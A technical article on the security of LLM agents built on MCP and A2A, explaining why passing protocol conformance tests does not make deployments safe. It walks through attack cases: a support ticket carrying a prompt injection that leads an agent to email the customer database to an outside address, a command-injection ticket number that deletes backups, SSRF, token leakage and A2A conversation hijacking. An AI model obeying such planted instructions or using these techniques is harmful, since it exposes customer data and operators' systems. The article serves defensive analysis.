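# Runtime security of LLM agents beyond protocol conformance testing

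## What agent protocols standardise and what conforming to one means

An LLM agent is a large language model (LLM) that a program runs in a loop. The model reads text and produces either an answer or a request for an action, known as a tool call. A tool call names a function, such as one that looks up an order, and gives its arguments. The program runs the function and adds the result to the text, and the model continues from there. The model itself only produces text, so an agent can change things in the world only through tool calls. *A Comparative Study of MCP and A2A for Inter-Agent Coordination* (Predoaia, Vu and colleagues, 2026) similarly defines agents as LLM-based components that execute multi-step tasks within a software system.

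Two open protocols now carry much of this traffic. Agents use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which appeared in late 2024, to reach tools and data. They use Agent2Agent (A2A), which Google published in April 2025, to find other agents and hand them tasks. Most developers build on a software library, or SDK, that implements the protocol for them. MCP's main SDKs get close to half a billion downloads a month, according to the protocol's July 2026 release post (Model Context Protocol, 2026). More than 150 organisations back A2A, according to the developer guide *A2A v1.0* (Ghumare, 2026).

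An agent protocol specifies the form of messages and the order in which programs may send them. A conformance test checks that an implementation follows the specification. Runtime security protects a deployed agent, and the people whose data it handles, while the agent runs, regardless of the form its messages take. A system can do well on conformance and badly on runtime security, or the reverse.

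For example, a company might use an agent to answer support tickets. The agent can read tickets, query the customer database and send email, each through a separate MCP server.

### One tool call in MCP

MCP divides the work among three kinds of program, described in the Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026). The host is the application that runs the model, here the company's support application. A server offers tools or data. A client is a connector inside the host that talks to exactly one server, so the support application has three clients. One of the protocol's stated design principles is that servers should not be able to read the whole conversation or see into one another, so the host keeps the full conversation and each server receives only what its own client sends.

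The current specification is identified by its date, 2026-07-28. In earlier versions, a client and a server opened their connection with a handshake and could then maintain a session. The current version has no handshake or sessions, and each request carries everything the server needs to process it.

The host must learn that a tool exists before an agent can call it, so the client sends the ticket server a `tools/list` request. (The client can optionally send `server/discover` first, and every server must answer it with the protocol versions and features it supports.) The server replies to `tools/list` with a list of tools, each with a name, a description in ordinary language and an input schema, which formally specifies the arguments the tool accepts. The ticket server offers one tool, `get_ticket`, which takes one argument. The host combines the lists from all its servers into one registry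 and makes it available to the model, as the Model Context Protocol's *Architecture overview* describes.

A support worker now asks the agent to deal with ticket 4812. The model produces a call to `get_ticket`. The host intercepts it and finds the right client, and the client sends this request to the ticket server:

```json
{
  "jsonrpc": "2.0",
  "id": 7,
  "method": "tools/call",
  "params": {
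    "name": "get_ticket",
    "arguments": { "ticket_id": "4812" },
    "_meta": {
      "io.modelcontextprotocol/protocolVersion": "2026-07-28",
      "io.modelcontextprotocol/clientCapabilities": {},
      "io.modelcontextprotocol/clientInfo": {
        "name": "support-desk", "version": "1.0"
      }
    }
  }
}
```

The first line refers to JSON-RPC, an older and more general convention for asking another program to run a function. The `_meta` block replaces the old handshake. It must include the protocol version and the client's capabilities, and it should include the client's name. The Model Context Protocol's *Overview* (2026) requires a server to reject a request that lacks a compulsory field, with error code -32602. Over HTTP, the client also copies the method and the tool's name into the headers, so that programs along the route can direct or limit traffic without reading the body.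 According to Google's *Scaling AI Agent Infrastructure with the MCP Stateless Updates*, the server rejects the request if the headers and body disagree.

The ticket server looks up the ticket and sends a response that repeats the id 7, gives a `resultType` of `complete`, and contains a list of content items, in this case a single item with the text of the ticket. The host then appends that text to the conversation. The sample code in the Model Context Protocol (MCP) overview handles the tool call in three lines, which find the client for the tool, call the tool, and add the result to the conversation. The model's context, the text from which it produces its next output, now contains the customer's words along with the company's instructions and the support worker's request. The overview describes MCP as a protocol for exchanging context only, so the host decides how to arrange that context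 and how to use the model.

### One task in A2A

Suppose a customer asks in a different ticket where a parcel is, and the courier runs its own agent. The support agent could pass the question to that agent over A2A. It would first fetch the courier's Agent Card, a document at a fixed web path (`/.well-known/agent-card.json`) that gives the agent's identity, skills, address and login method. The card lists the available connections in order of preference, and the support agent uses the first one it can.

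The client then sends a `SendMessage` request with the question. The courier's agent can answer directly, which suits a simple request, or it can open a task, a unit of work with its own identifier and state. A task starts as submitted or working. It may pause because the agent needs more input or a login, and it ends as completed, failed, cancelled or rejected. The client can check the state at intervals, hold a connection open for updates, or register a web address where the courier's agent posts them. A completed task's output, which A2A calls an artifact, contains the answer, in this case the parcel's location. The support agent can then use that text much as it used the ticket's text.

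A2A treats the remote agent as opaque, as Ghumare puts it. The client gets a card, a task identifier and a series of states, but no information about the other agent's model, memory, tools or plan. A state of "completed" is therefore the courier's agent reporting on itself, and the client would see the same state if that agent had looked through ten other customers' records while handling the task.

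MCP and A2A differ in how much of the coordination between agents they standardise. Predoaia and colleagues built the same system once on each protocol, with several agents that turn a written description into a software model and check one another's work. The MCP implementation was simpler, but the developers had to write the tracking of conversations and tasks themselves. A2A supplied both but made the implementation considerably more complex. The comparison covers one narrow scenario and is presented as an experience report. The difference matters for security because each application's developers write whatever the protocol leaves out, and a protocol test has no rules for judging that code.

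### MUST, SHOULD and MAY

MCP uses capitalised keywords to indicate how binding each rule is, with meanings defined in BCP 14, a convention of internet standards. MUST marks an absolute requirement, SHOULD marks a rule that an implementer may set aside for a good reason after weighing the consequences, and MAY marks something optional.

The Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), the part of the specification that governs tool calls, has rules of each strength. A server that offers tools MUST declare that it does so, and it MAY return links to further data. Human approval is recommended but not required. There SHOULD always be a person who can refuse a tool call, and applications SHOULD show confirmation prompts. Clients SHOULD also show users the inputs of a call before sending it, to prevent data leaks, and SHOULD validate results before passing them to the model. A host that follows none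 of these four recommendations breaks no requirement, so the support application can send email without asking anyone and still conform in the strict sense.

Some security rules are MUST requirements. Servers have to validate inputs, implement "proper access controls", limit the rate of calls and sanitise outputs. These rules differ from the rule that a response repeats the id of its request, which anyone can check by comparing the two messages. The messages aren't enough to judge whether access controls are proper, because that depends on a policy that the company has to supply.

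### Conformance, interoperability and security

An implementation conforms to a protocol if it follows the specification, and two implementations interoperate if they can get work done together. Neither property guarantees the other. For example, an A2A client that strictly follows version 0.3 gets an error from an agent that strictly follows only version 1.0, even though both conform to their own version. Programs that break the specification can also interoperate. According to Ghumare, version 0.3 servers tolerated agents that mixed a quick reply with task updates in one stream. These agents interoperated for months, although the specification forbade the mixing. Version 1.0 servers enforce the rule and return an error, and this has become the most common way for working agents to break when their developers upgrade.

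Security depends on who may want to abuse a system and what they could damage. A protocol can help where the danger is visible in a message, but many harms are not. For example, clients can register web addresses for updates under A2A, and an agent should refuse to call an address inside a private network because an attacker could otherwise use the agent to reach machines behind a firewall. A program can check for this by comparing the address in the message with a list of private ranges.

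### Valid messages that leak a database

A prompt injection is text in an agent's input that the model follows as if it were an instruction from the user. For example, a support ticket might contain an ordinary complaint followed by a request to email the full customer list to an outside address, and the agent complies. *Securing the Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2025) lists support tickets among the sources of user-written text that could carry such instructions.

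After the ticket arrives, the model calls the database server's query tool, and the server returns the customer records. The model then calls the email server's `send_email` tool with the outside address as recipient and the records as the body. Every message is well formed and in the right order. Both requests contain the required fields, their arguments fit the schemas, and each response has the same id as its request. The agent uses its own credentials, which permit it to query the database and send email.

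Suppose a second company runs the same software and receives a ticket with the same wording, but the head of marketing filed it and the address belongs to the firm contracted to post the company's catalogues. The agent makes the same calls and sends the same email, and nobody is harmed. If that contract had ended yesterday, however, today's email would be a breach, even though the messages would be identical.

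In general terms, let *m* be the complete record of messages and *w* the facts outside it, such as who wrote the ticket and whether the recipient has a right to the data. Whether the messages conform is a function of *m* alone, C(*m*), while whether the system does harm depends on both, H(*m*, *w*). The two companies have the same *m* but different *w*, and H differs between them, so no function of *m* alone can equal H. A better test of the messages would catch more malformed ones but would still give both companies the same result.

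Whether the first company's ticket server broke the rule that servers must sanitise their outputs depends on how the rule is read, because the specification gives no criterion for sanitising. On the usual reading, a server complies if it strips out control characters and active markup, even if it leaves English sentences unchanged. On a stricter reading, the server should have removed the instruction. It would then have to remove the stranger's sentence but keep the marketing head's identical one, which requires information about who wrote each. Conformance would therefore depend on *w*, and a test that examines only messages could not establish it.

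The missing facts could also be added to the messages, with one field for the author of each text and another for the purpose of each email, but this would help only a program that has reason to believe the fields. In the Model Context Protocol, for example, client and server names are self-reported. The protocol does not verify them, and under its rules implementations SHOULD NOT rely on them for security decisions. An author field would need to be verified by a system outside the message format, such as a login system that ties the ticket to a known employee.

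The division of labour in MCP widens the gap at the servers. MCP isolates servers, so the email server receives an address and a body, but not the ticket or any indication that the body came from the customer database. Only the host has all three exchanges, so only the host can connect them.

Messages can still be useful evidence. An email that sends ten thousand customer records to an unfamiliar address is suspicious, and a program that watches for such emails will stop some thefts. But the program has to guess *w* from *m*, so it will sometimes flag legitimate messages and sometimes miss thefts.

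### Harmless messages that break the rules

A request can also violate the protocol without causing harm. The Model Context Protocol's release post includes a sample tool call, a search for "otters", whose `_meta` block contains the client's name but omits the two required fields, presumably for readability. A server that follows the specification must reject this request, while a lenient server would run the search, and both outcomes are harmless.

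Google's post on the same release shows a server reply that asks the user to confirm the deletion of three files but spells the result type `inputRequired`. The specification spells it `input_required` and requires clients to treat unrecognised types as invalid. The reply is a safeguard, but it fails a conformance check, and a strict client that discards it will not go on to confirm the deletion.

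In the support example, suppose one email server returns badly formed responses but can deliver only to addresses inside the company, while another returns well-formed responses and can deliver to any address. Only the second would pass a conformance test. On security grounds alone, the company should choose the first, because an attacker could not use it to send the stolen list outside the company.

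### What MCP leaves to its implementers

The 2025-11-25 version of the Model Context Protocol (MCP) *Specification* sets out principles on user consent, privacy and tool safety, but states that MCP "cannot enforce these security principles at the protocol level". The draft of the 2026-07-28 revision keeps that sentence word for word. Both versions then list what implementers SHOULD do, including building consent flows and access controls into their applications.

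One of the principles is that hosts "must obtain explicit user consent before invoking any tool". The "must" is in lower case, and under BCP 14 these words have their defined meanings only in capitals. The principle is therefore formally advice, though it sounds like the firmest protection in the document. The final July text is consistent with that, since its rules for tools make human approval a SHOULD.

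The Model Context Protocol maintainers apply the same boundary to security reports. They count token leaks, authorisation bypasses and similar failures as vulnerabilities when they arise from flaws in the specification or the official SDKs, but the customer list can be stolen without a flaw in either.

Before the July revision, the US National Security Agency (NSA) concluded in an information sheet that the MCP specification "falls short on key security and privacy protections", and named querying health records as a use where the gaps matter. A later version can close some of those gaps, and the July revision did tighten the rules on authorisation. But a new version cannot supply the facts about who wrote a ticket or who may receive a customer list, because those belong to the company that deploys the agent. The architecture makes the host responsible for applying them, and the host is the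 part of the system whose inner workings MCP specifies least.

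## How conformance tests work and what a pass leaves unchecked

The MCP project publishes a conformance suite, a program that exchanges messages with an MCP implementation and checks them against the specification. It tests clients and servers and, less extensively, authorisation servers, the programs that handle logins. It has no mode for testing the host, which decides what the model reads and which of the model's calls to send.

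### Scenarios and checks

The suite consists of scenarios, each a scripted exchange on one topic, such as listing tools or logging in. A scenario contains one or more checks, and each check passes or fails on a single point.

Model Context Protocol's *MCP Conformance Test Framework* describes two main modes. In server mode, the suite acts as a client that connects to a running server, sends test requests and checks the responses. In client mode, it starts a test server, launches the client with that server's address, and records what the client sends. The `initialize` scenario, for example, checks that a client sends its protocol version, name and version number, and that it handles the server's reply. This scenario applies to older versions of MCP, which open with a handshake.

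SDK developers usually run the server scenarios against a reference server, a sample program that exercises the SDK's features, so a pass is evidence about the SDK. The support company's ticket server might use the same SDK, but testing the reference server never runs the code the company wrote to look up tickets. The company can also run the suite on its own server. In September 2026, Carleton (2026), who drives MCP's conformance testing, announced a hosted version of the suite for deployed clients and servers.

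### Simulated attacks on a login

The suite's login scenarios come closest to testing security. When an MCP server requires a login, the client sends the user to an authorisation server. That server returns a code, which the client exchanges for an access token. A client that deals with several authorisation servers is vulnerable to a mix-up attack, in which an attacker who controls one of them tricks the client into handing over a code issued by another.

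As a defence, the authorisation server includes its own identifier, the issuer, in its response, and the client compares it with the issuer it expected. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) adopted this defence in SEP-2468, a Specification Enhancement Proposal, which is the type of document contributors use to change the protocol. Clients MUST make the comparison whenever the issuer is present, but authorisation servers only SHOULD include the issuer, because not all of them send it.

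In May 2026, the pull request *feat(sep-2468): cover the remaining untested traceability rows* by pcarleton (2026) added two scenarios for these rules to the suite. In one, the test authorisation server publishes a description of itself that names `https://attacker.example.com` as the issuer, although the client fetched the description from a different address. The description also lists login addresses that appear nowhere else, so any request to them shows that the client trusted a document it should have rejected.

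In the other scenario, the issuer in the response differs from the expected one only by a slash at the end. The specification requires an exact string comparison, but a client that tidies up web addresses before comparing them will treat the two as equal. To check the scenario, pcarleton built a client with this flaw. It passed all 14 checks in an existing issuer scenario and failed only the new one. A client can therefore pass every existing check on a topic and still have a security flaw, which goes undetected until someone adds a check with the input that triggers it.

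The pull request also excludes two rules about the authorisation server. The suite cannot yet complete a login against an authorisation server under test, so it never receives the response those rules govern.

### What a successful run can contain

Most SDKs fail some scenarios while their developers catch up with the specification. The suite lets them list these expected failures in a file, so that an automated test run can still catch new errors. The run fails only if an unlisted scenario fails or a listed one passes. The second case forces the developers to delete the outdated entry.

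An entry can cover a whole scenario or a single check. According to comments in the web framework Plain's own list, an entry for a whole scenario hides every failure in it, including new ones, while an entry for a single check leaves the other checks in force. If a developer lists a partly working login scenario as a whole, a later code change could make its attack checks fail without any warning from the suite.

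Some tests also run without counting towards the score. attesto_mcp_server's *Conformance evidence* documents such a run for an Elixir server library. For the 2026-07-28 specification, the suite selected 50 scenarios and scored 37, all of which the library passed. Of the other 13, four passed and nine failed, with 30 failed assertions between them, and the run still ended in success. The nine failures all concern Tasks, an optional extension that the library switches off and does not advertise, so leaving them out of the score is reasonable, but a reader who saw only "37 of 37" would not know about them. The page also states that its developers used no list of expected failures, and it describes the results as evidence and not a certification.

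### How a new rule gets its test

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) specification is written in English, and each SDK's developers translate it into code themselves. Tests used to be written after a rule was final, if at all, and they sometimes showed that two supposedly compliant SDKs behaved differently. SEP-2484 requires a test before a rule can become final. According to Carleton, the July 2026 specification was the first release under this requirement.

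A proposal that changes observable behaviour can now become final only if a scenario for it has been added to the suite, the scenario passes against the proposal's reference implementation, and a traceability file is included. The file has a row for each MUST, MUST NOT, SHOULD and SHOULD NOT in the proposal, and each row names the check that tests the rule or gives a reason for leaving it out. A failed check on a SHOULD rule produces only a warning, and MAY rules need no row. After pcarleton's pull request, the file for the issuer rules had nine rows, of which six named a check and three gave a reason for exclusion.

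SEP-2484 allows two reasons for leaving a rule untested. The suite may lack the means to test the rule, as with the authorisation servers, in which case the row should link to an open issue about it. Or the other side of the connection may be unable to observe whether an implementation follows the rule, as with rules about what a client displays on screen.

Behaviour is observable if it shows up in messages, web headers, the opening and closing of connections, or the output of a local program. SEP-2484 exempts proposals that have no such behaviour, including security recommendations about "implementation hardening rather than wire-level requirements". Advice that hosts should ask a person before emailing customer data would be exempt, because the email server receives the same request whether or not anyone approved it. SEP-2484 requires no security tests beyond those that a proposal's own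 MUST rules call for.

This limit makes sense for a compatibility test, since two testers examining the same exchange should reach the same verdict. But a complete traceability file can therefore leave most of a system's security untested. When a rule has a check, its row shows only that the check exists. The proposal's sponsor confirms that the file is complete but does not review the test code, which goes through the suite's ordinary review. The requirement is not retroactive, so rules finalized before it took effect get tests only if someone volunteers to write them.

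### SDK tiers

The official SDKs fall into three tiers, based partly on these tests. Tier 1 requires a 100% pass rate and Tier 2 requires 80%, while Tier 3 is for experimental, partial or specialised SDKs. The rate covers only required tests for the specification version that the SDK targets. According to the Model Context Protocol's tier rules, it excludes pending or skipped tests, tests of experimental features, and most backward-compatibility tests. It also excludes any test under dispute because an implementer believes it contradicts the specification. The specification prevails in such disputes.

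An SDK in Tier 1 can drop to Tier 2 if any test fails continuously for four weeks, and one in Tier 2 can drop to Tier 3 if more than 20% of tests do. Tier assessments use a fixed release of the suite, so a new check doesn't affect any SDK's tier until the next assessment adopts a newer release. This gives developers a stable target, but an SDK can keep its 100% score for a while after someone adds a check it would fail.

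The tiers do contain some security information of another type. They are based partly on how quickly maintainers resolve critical bugs, which include any vulnerability that scores at least 7.0 on CVSS, a ten-point severity scale. A company choosing an SDK can therefore see how fast its maintainers fix serious flaws once they know of them.

### A2A's two kits

A2A has separate kits for conformance and interoperability. The conformance kit is a2aproject's *A2A Protocol Technology Compatibility Kit (TCK)*. Its version for A2A 0.3.0 tests an agent against what the agent's card declares. Tests of core features are compulsory. Tests of an optional feature, such as streaming, are compulsory if the card lists the feature and skipped if it doesn't. The kit therefore catches agents that advertise features they lack. If an agent declares several transports (technical routes for sending messages), the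 kit also checks that they behave alike.

This version summarises the results as a compliance level. An agent earns the "recommended" level, which the kit describes as production-ready, by passing all compulsory tests, at least 85% of the tests for declared features and at least 75% of the quality tests. The quality tests cover simultaneous requests, unusual characters, extreme values and recovery from errors. These matter for reliability, but none of them would reveal that an agent misuses customer data. One of the kit's sample scripts approves deployment once the compulsory tests pass, and a company could easily mistake that approval for evidence that the agent is secure.

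Developers began rewriting the kit for A2A 1.0 in January 2026, with the pull request *Refactoring* by maeste (2026). The instructions for the newer version, reproduced in SkillsMP's *run-tck*, follow the specification's keywords more closely. Failing a MUST test blocks compatibility, failing a SHOULD test does not, and the kit skips MAY tests for features the agent does not declare. Its reports list the result for each requirement on each transport, which is more informative than a single level.

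a2aproject's interoperability kit, *ITK* (2026), tests whether agents built on different SDKs can pass messages along a chain. The test runner sends the first agent a nested instruction, and each agent unpacks one layer and forwards the rest to the next. The kit plans a route that uses every directed connection between two agents exactly once. Three agents have six such connections, which the route 1→2→1→3→2→3→1 covers. When the message gets back to the first agent, that agent returns a record of the route, and the runner checks it.

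In May 2026, the kit's backlog still included error handling, validation of Agent Cards, and checks that messages match the protocol's schemas. Its test agents are built to parse and forward the instruction, so a successful circuit shows that messages get through, but not whether a deployed agent should forward a particular task. The two kits complement each other, and Quarkus' *A2A Java SDK 1.0.0.Final Released* reports that the official Java SDK uses both.

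### What the suites are good for

Carleton (2026) argued at an MCP conference in April that conformance tests prevent whole categories of bugs, help people generate new implementations, give the SDK tiers a factual basis and strengthen security by simulating attacks. The issuer scenarios support the security claim. A client that fails them could give an attacker access to a user's account, and the suite finds the flaw without anyone reading the client's code.

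Regular testing also catches changes that undo earlier fixes. If a later change removes the issuer comparison, the next run fails unless that failure is on the list of expected failures.

Writing a test also exposes ambiguous rules, because the author has to decide which behaviour passes. Ambiguity can become a security problem when two programs interpret the same message differently. For example, a gateway might approve a request because its header names a harmless tool, while the server runs a dangerous tool named in the body. A test scenario can check that servers reject such mismatches, as MCP requires.

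### Rules that the SDKs drop

The conformance suites mostly send correct messages and check that an implementation handles them correctly. An implementation should also reject incorrect messages. *MCPGuard* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) examines how well the official SDKs do this, using a tool that compares the specification directly with an SDK's code.

They define a conformance gap as a constraint that the specification declares and the SDK does not enforce. Let *S* be the set of structural constraints, which concern the form of single messages, and *B* the set of behavioural constraints, which concern what a program may do in a given situation. Let *V*(*I*) be the constraints that implementation *I* enforces. Then

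Gap(*I*) = (*S* \ *V*(*I*)) ∪ (*B* \ *V*(*I*)).

In words, the gap contains every structural and every behavioural constraint that is missing from the enforced ones.

The tool searches for the two types separately. For the structural type, it reads MCP's machine-readable schema and records each constraint as a message type, a location in the message, a kind of constraint and an expected value. It then extracts the corresponding checks from the SDK and compares the two lists mechanically.

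An MCP server can request a response from the host's model, and `costPriority` indicates how important low cost is for that request. The schema limits it to numbers from 0 to 1. The Python SDK defined it only as an optional number, with no limits, so the tool flagged a possible gap. The tool then passed the value 1001.0 to the SDK, which accepted it. The TypeScript SDK enforced the limits.

Behavioural rules have no such counterpart in the schema. For these, the tool collects sentences with words like MUST from the specification and finds the SDK functions that seem relevant. It then asks an LLM three times whether the code omits the required check, and keeps the candidate if at least two answers are yes. For example, one rule forbids servers from asking the user for information in a mode that the client does not support. The tool found a function that checked whether the client supported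 such requests in general, but not whether it supported the particular mode.

A final adjudication step tests the candidates from both tracks. For a structural candidate, the tool builds a message that breaks the rule and sends it to the SDK. For a behavioural one, it examines the surrounding code and, where possible, runs a short exchange that should fail. This step removed 51 of the 83 candidates, confirming 27 of the 44 structural ones but only 5 of the 39 behavioural ones. In one rejected case, the LLM had found no check that a connection was ready for requests, but another layer of the SDK contained the check and refused the message. An LLM's reading of part of a program is therefore weak evidence of a gap.

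| Result | Python SDK 1.26.0 | TypeScript SDK 1.29.0 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Structural gaps | 11 | 16 |
| Behavioural gaps | 2 | 3 |
| All confirmed gaps | 13 | 19 |
| Official suite, checks passed | 42 of 42 | 42 of 42 |

Seven of the gaps occur in both SDKs, so the 32 findings involve 25 different constraints. The SDKs' developers reproduced and confirmed the findings. The SDKs may well have more gaps, because the tool could find relevant code for only about 70% of the behavioural rules.

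Neither the official suite, which passed both SDKs, nor a second suite from Yaw Labs exposed any of the gaps. Sun and colleagues attribute this mainly to the inputs, because a suite can find a missing limit only if it sends a value outside that limit. Sometimes the suite's client software blocks a malformed value before it is sent. In the comparison, both suites ran against each SDK's reference server. Because a client receives `costPriority`, checks on a server were unlikely to reveal that gap.

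### From a gap to an attack

A structural gap may not be exploitable. Of the 27 found, 21 are missing format checks, most often a check that a text is a well-formed web address or other identifier. Whether accepting a malformed address does harm depends on what the application does with it. Adding the check would offer limited protection, because an attacker can supply a well-formed address. The `costPriority` gap could matter if a host multiplied the number by a score for each model, since a value of 1001 would outweigh every other factor and make the host choose the cheapest model. A host that enforces its own limit on the value would be unaffected.

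Sun and colleagues also tested whether gaps in the TypeScript SDK reach deployed systems by sending malformed values to 32 public servers run by companies such as Adobe, Google and Microsoft. All 32 accepted a malformed website address and a malformed icon address in the information a client gives about itself when it connects. This is good evidence that the missing checks are widespread, but it does not show that any server was in danger, because a server may ignore a client's icon.

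The same test gave different results with a more consequential field, the identifier in a request to read a resource (MCP's term for a piece of data on a server). The server has to act on this identifier to answer the request. Of the 32 servers, 21 could handle such requests. When the identifier was malformed, 15 of the 21 rejected it, five looked for the resource and reported that it did not exist, and one accepted the request. Most of these servers thus had a working check where the value mattered, despite the gaps in the SDK.

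The results also come from slightly older versions of MCP and its SDKs. Sun and colleagues tested against the November 2025 specification and finished their experiments by 10 July 2026. The revision of 28 July removed the handshake that carried two of their three probes, and both SDKs have since reached version 2. Learning which gaps remain would require repeating the tests.

### A broader count of missing rules

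An earlier study used a looser standard and reported far more problems. In *Compatibility at a Cost*, Yang, Bai and Lu (2026) counted 275 clauses in the June 2025 specification and checked all ten official SDKs against them. Their tool lists each SDK's functions and the conditions under which the code calls them. An LLM then uses this list to find the code relevant to each clause and judge whether it implements the clause. The tool reported 1,270 omissions.

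Yang and colleagues attribute the omissions to the design of MCP. Only 59 of the 275 clauses (21.5%) are unconditional MUST rules. The rest are recommendations, options, or rules that apply only in certain situations, and they argue that SDK developers feel free to skip these. Their own counts give little support to this explanation, because the SDKs omitted unconditional rules about as often as the other clauses. Across all ten SDKs, the omissions were 275 of 590 for unconditional rules (about 47%) and 995 of 2,160 for the other clauses (about 46%), counting each clause once per SDK.

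The study then used an LLM to judge which omissions were exploitable, meaning that they could give an attacker control over a message's content or timing. The LLM marked 1,265 of the 1,270 omissions as exploitable. Because this step excluded only five, it hardly separates dangerous omissions from harmless ones, and 1,265 is better read as a count of omissions than as a count of vulnerabilities.

The Python SDK did not automatically notify clients when a server changed its list of tools, as a SHOULD rule recommends. Yang and colleagues point out that a malicious server could quietly rewrite a tool's description to include hostile instructions. But whoever runs a malicious server also controls its code and could leave out the notification on any SDK. The missing feature mainly affects non-malicious servers, whose clients are not notified of legitimate changes.

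The other example is more serious. Clients MUST NOT send a server an access token that a different server's login system issued. The Python SDK checked only that a token existed and had not expired before sending it. A token for the company's database could therefore reach another server, whose operator might use it. The SDK's maintainers gave this issue their highest priority.

The study's strongest evidence is that most of the reported omissions are real. Three experts reviewed 400 of the tool's judgements and found about 86% of the reported omissions correct, but only 65% for the Python SDK. The researchers also sent 26 reports to maintainers, who acknowledged 20 and gave five high priority. Neither result shows that the omissions are exploitable.

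The two studies differ most visibly on the Python SDK, where Yang and colleagues reported 93 omissions and Sun and colleagues confirmed 13. They used different versions of the specification, and Yang and colleagues included optional rules, while Sun and colleagues kept only violations confirmed by adjudication. The shorter list is more reliable for a developer deciding what to fix, but the longer one is a better source of ideas for new tests. MCP's maintainers invited Yang and colleagues to contribute runnable tests to the conformance effort. AgentRFC, another research tool, tests the protocol's rules themselves against security principles.

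### Ordinary flaws behind a correct interface

Besides implementing the protocol, an MCP server is an ordinary program, often one that anyone on the internet can reach, and it can have the same flaws as any web service. The paper *MCPGuard* (2025), which shares only its name with the later study, explains that such flaws can be worse in MCP because an LLM generates the arguments of a tool call and servers often pass them straight to the underlying tool.

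Suppose the company's ticket server looks up a ticket by running an operating system command that includes the ticket number. The schema defines the number as text. A request for the ticket `4812; rm -r backups` fits the schema, but many systems would run the text after the semicolon as a second command and delete the backups. This is called command injection. The request and the response can both be well formed, and a conformance test that requests ticket 4812 will receive the correct response. An attacker can send the malicious request directly if the server is open to the internet, or write a support ticket that leads the model to produce it.

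In server-side request forgery, an attacker uses a server to reach addresses that are closed to outsiders. If the ticket server offers a tool that fetches attachments from a web address, the attacker can supply an address inside the company's network. A common target is a cloud provider's metadata service, which answers only requests from inside and may return login credentials.

Missing login is a third flaw of this kind. MCP makes OAuth, the standard login method, optional, so a server can conform to the protocol even if it lets anyone on the internet query its database.

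Padilla (2026), in *Exposed by Design*, looked for such flaws in servers on the public internet in July 2026. Padilla, an independent researcher, confirmed 640 working MCP servers and ran active tests on 414 of them. These are the main results:

| Finding | Servers, of 414 tested |
|---|---:|
| No OAuth | 380 |
| Command injection | 38 |
| Server-side request forgery | 29 |
| Tokens or credentials exposed in responses | 18 |

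The first figure, 92%, includes servers that used fixed tokens or keys instead of OAuth. In the one scan that separately recorded servers with no login, 106 of 464 (23%) offered tools without requiring any credential. Padilla also left out servers that answered the first contact with a login error. That removed many well-protected servers from the sample and raised both percentages, so neither is a good estimate for MCP servers in general.

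The figures for the other flaws probably include false alarms. Padilla's tool counted a server as open to command injection if the test text reappeared in its output, if the response time changed in a way that suggested an injection, or if an error message revealed how the program worked. A harmless server that repeats the user's input in an error message could meet the first condition. One finding of request forgery was based on a response that took 11.9 seconds instead of the normal 0.3. Padilla reviewed the stronger findings by hand and wrote 68 security advisories across all categories, of which 19 were public at the time of writing. Three days after one scan, 42% of the servers in it had disappeared.

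Public vulnerability records confirm that command injection occurs in real MCP software. *Tracing MCP Security Vulnerabilities* (2026) examined 119 entries in CVE, the public catalogue of known software flaws, and found that only 24 concerned the Model Context Protocol, since other things share the abbreviation. Most of the 24 were of high or critical severity, and most involved command injection, remote code execution, or path traversal, in which an attacker uses a crafted file name to reach files outside the permitted folder. The flaws affected servers, clients and SDKs. The records cannot show how common each type of flaw is, because they run only to February 2026 and people are more likely to report severe flaws than minor ones.

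Developers can look for many of these flaws with tools that predate MCP. *MCP-in-SoS* (2026), for example, used the code scanner CodeQL to search open-source MCP servers for common programming weaknesses. A scanner can trace how a ticket number travels from a request into a system command, even if no test sends a semicolon. It cannot detect how a company has configured the running server, such as whether it requires a login, so finding configuration flaws requires security tests of the deployed system.

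## Attacks that obey every rule of the protocol

Conformance tests can't find faults in the specification itself. If the specification lacks a necessary rule, an implementation can follow every existing rule and still be vulnerable to attack. To find such gaps, researchers turn the specification into a model and search it for harmful sequences of messages that no rule forbids. Two teams have done this for agent protocols.

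### Searching A2A for missing rules

*A2ABREAK* (Lotfi, Rahman and colleagues, 2026) analyses version 1.0.0 of the A2A specification. It assumes an attacker who has a legitimate login, sends only valid messages, and may act as a client, a remote agent or an agent in the middle of a chain. All parties, including the attacker, follow every MUST and SHOULD rule and switch on every optional safeguard, such as signing the Agent Card, so the findings don't depend on developers skipping recommendations.

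An LLM first splits the specification into 929 statements, 283 of which describe how an interaction moves from one situation to another. The tool combines these 283 into a finite-state machine, a map of the situations an interaction can be in (states) and the steps between them (transitions). With duplicates merged, the map has 37 states and 76 transitions. An LLM then searches it for paths that an attacker could exploit.

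A path counts as a vulnerability only if compliant parties can carry out every step, the outcome violates a security goal stated in the specification, and no rule of any strength prevents it. Five runs produced 17 candidates. A verification step then tried to refute each one and accepted 16. Three of the researchers reviewed those 16 by hand. They confirmed 11, found one duplicate, and rejected four because existing rules blocked them. Excluding the duplicate, precision was 73.3% (11 of 15).

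Lotfi and colleagues also report an F1 score, which combines precision with recall (the share of real vulnerabilities found), of 84.6%. A precision of 11/15 gives exactly this score if recall is perfect:

F1 = 2 × (11/15) × 1 / (11/15 + 1) = 22/26 ≈ 84.6%.

The reviewers judged only candidates that the tool had proposed, so the score doesn't measure how many gaps the tool missed. The map seems to help. When the team gave Claude Opus 4.6 only the specification, the model proposed nine attacks in two runs, and the same verification step rejected all nine, mostly because an existing rule forbade one of the attack's steps.

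### Conversations without owners

In A2A, an identifier called `contextId` groups related tasks into one conversation. The remote agent can keep the conversation's history and use it in later answers. Each task belongs to the client that created it, and section 13.1 of the specification requires agents to check access to tasks. A client MAY start a new task in an existing conversation by supplying its `contextId`, but according to Lotfi and colleagues, no rule requires agents to check that the conversation belongs to that client.

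Suppose the support company's agent has arranged the return of a damaged parcel with the courier's agent, and the history contains the customer's address and an agreed refund. Another business client of the courier logs in with its own account, sends a message with the same `contextId`, and asks for a summary of what has been agreed. The courier's agent opens a new task and answers from the history. The access check on tasks doesn't help, because the second client owns the new task. That client could also add a false statement to the history, such as a change of address, and the courier's agent might rely on it the next time the support company writes.

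The proposed fix is for the server to record who created each conversation and reject messages from anyone except the creator and participants the creator has authorised.

The second client must learn the `contextId` before it can attack. If the identifiers are random, this requires a leak, for example through a log file. Although the gap permits careless agents, the courier could add an ownership check today without breaking any of the rules that Lotfi and colleagues cite.

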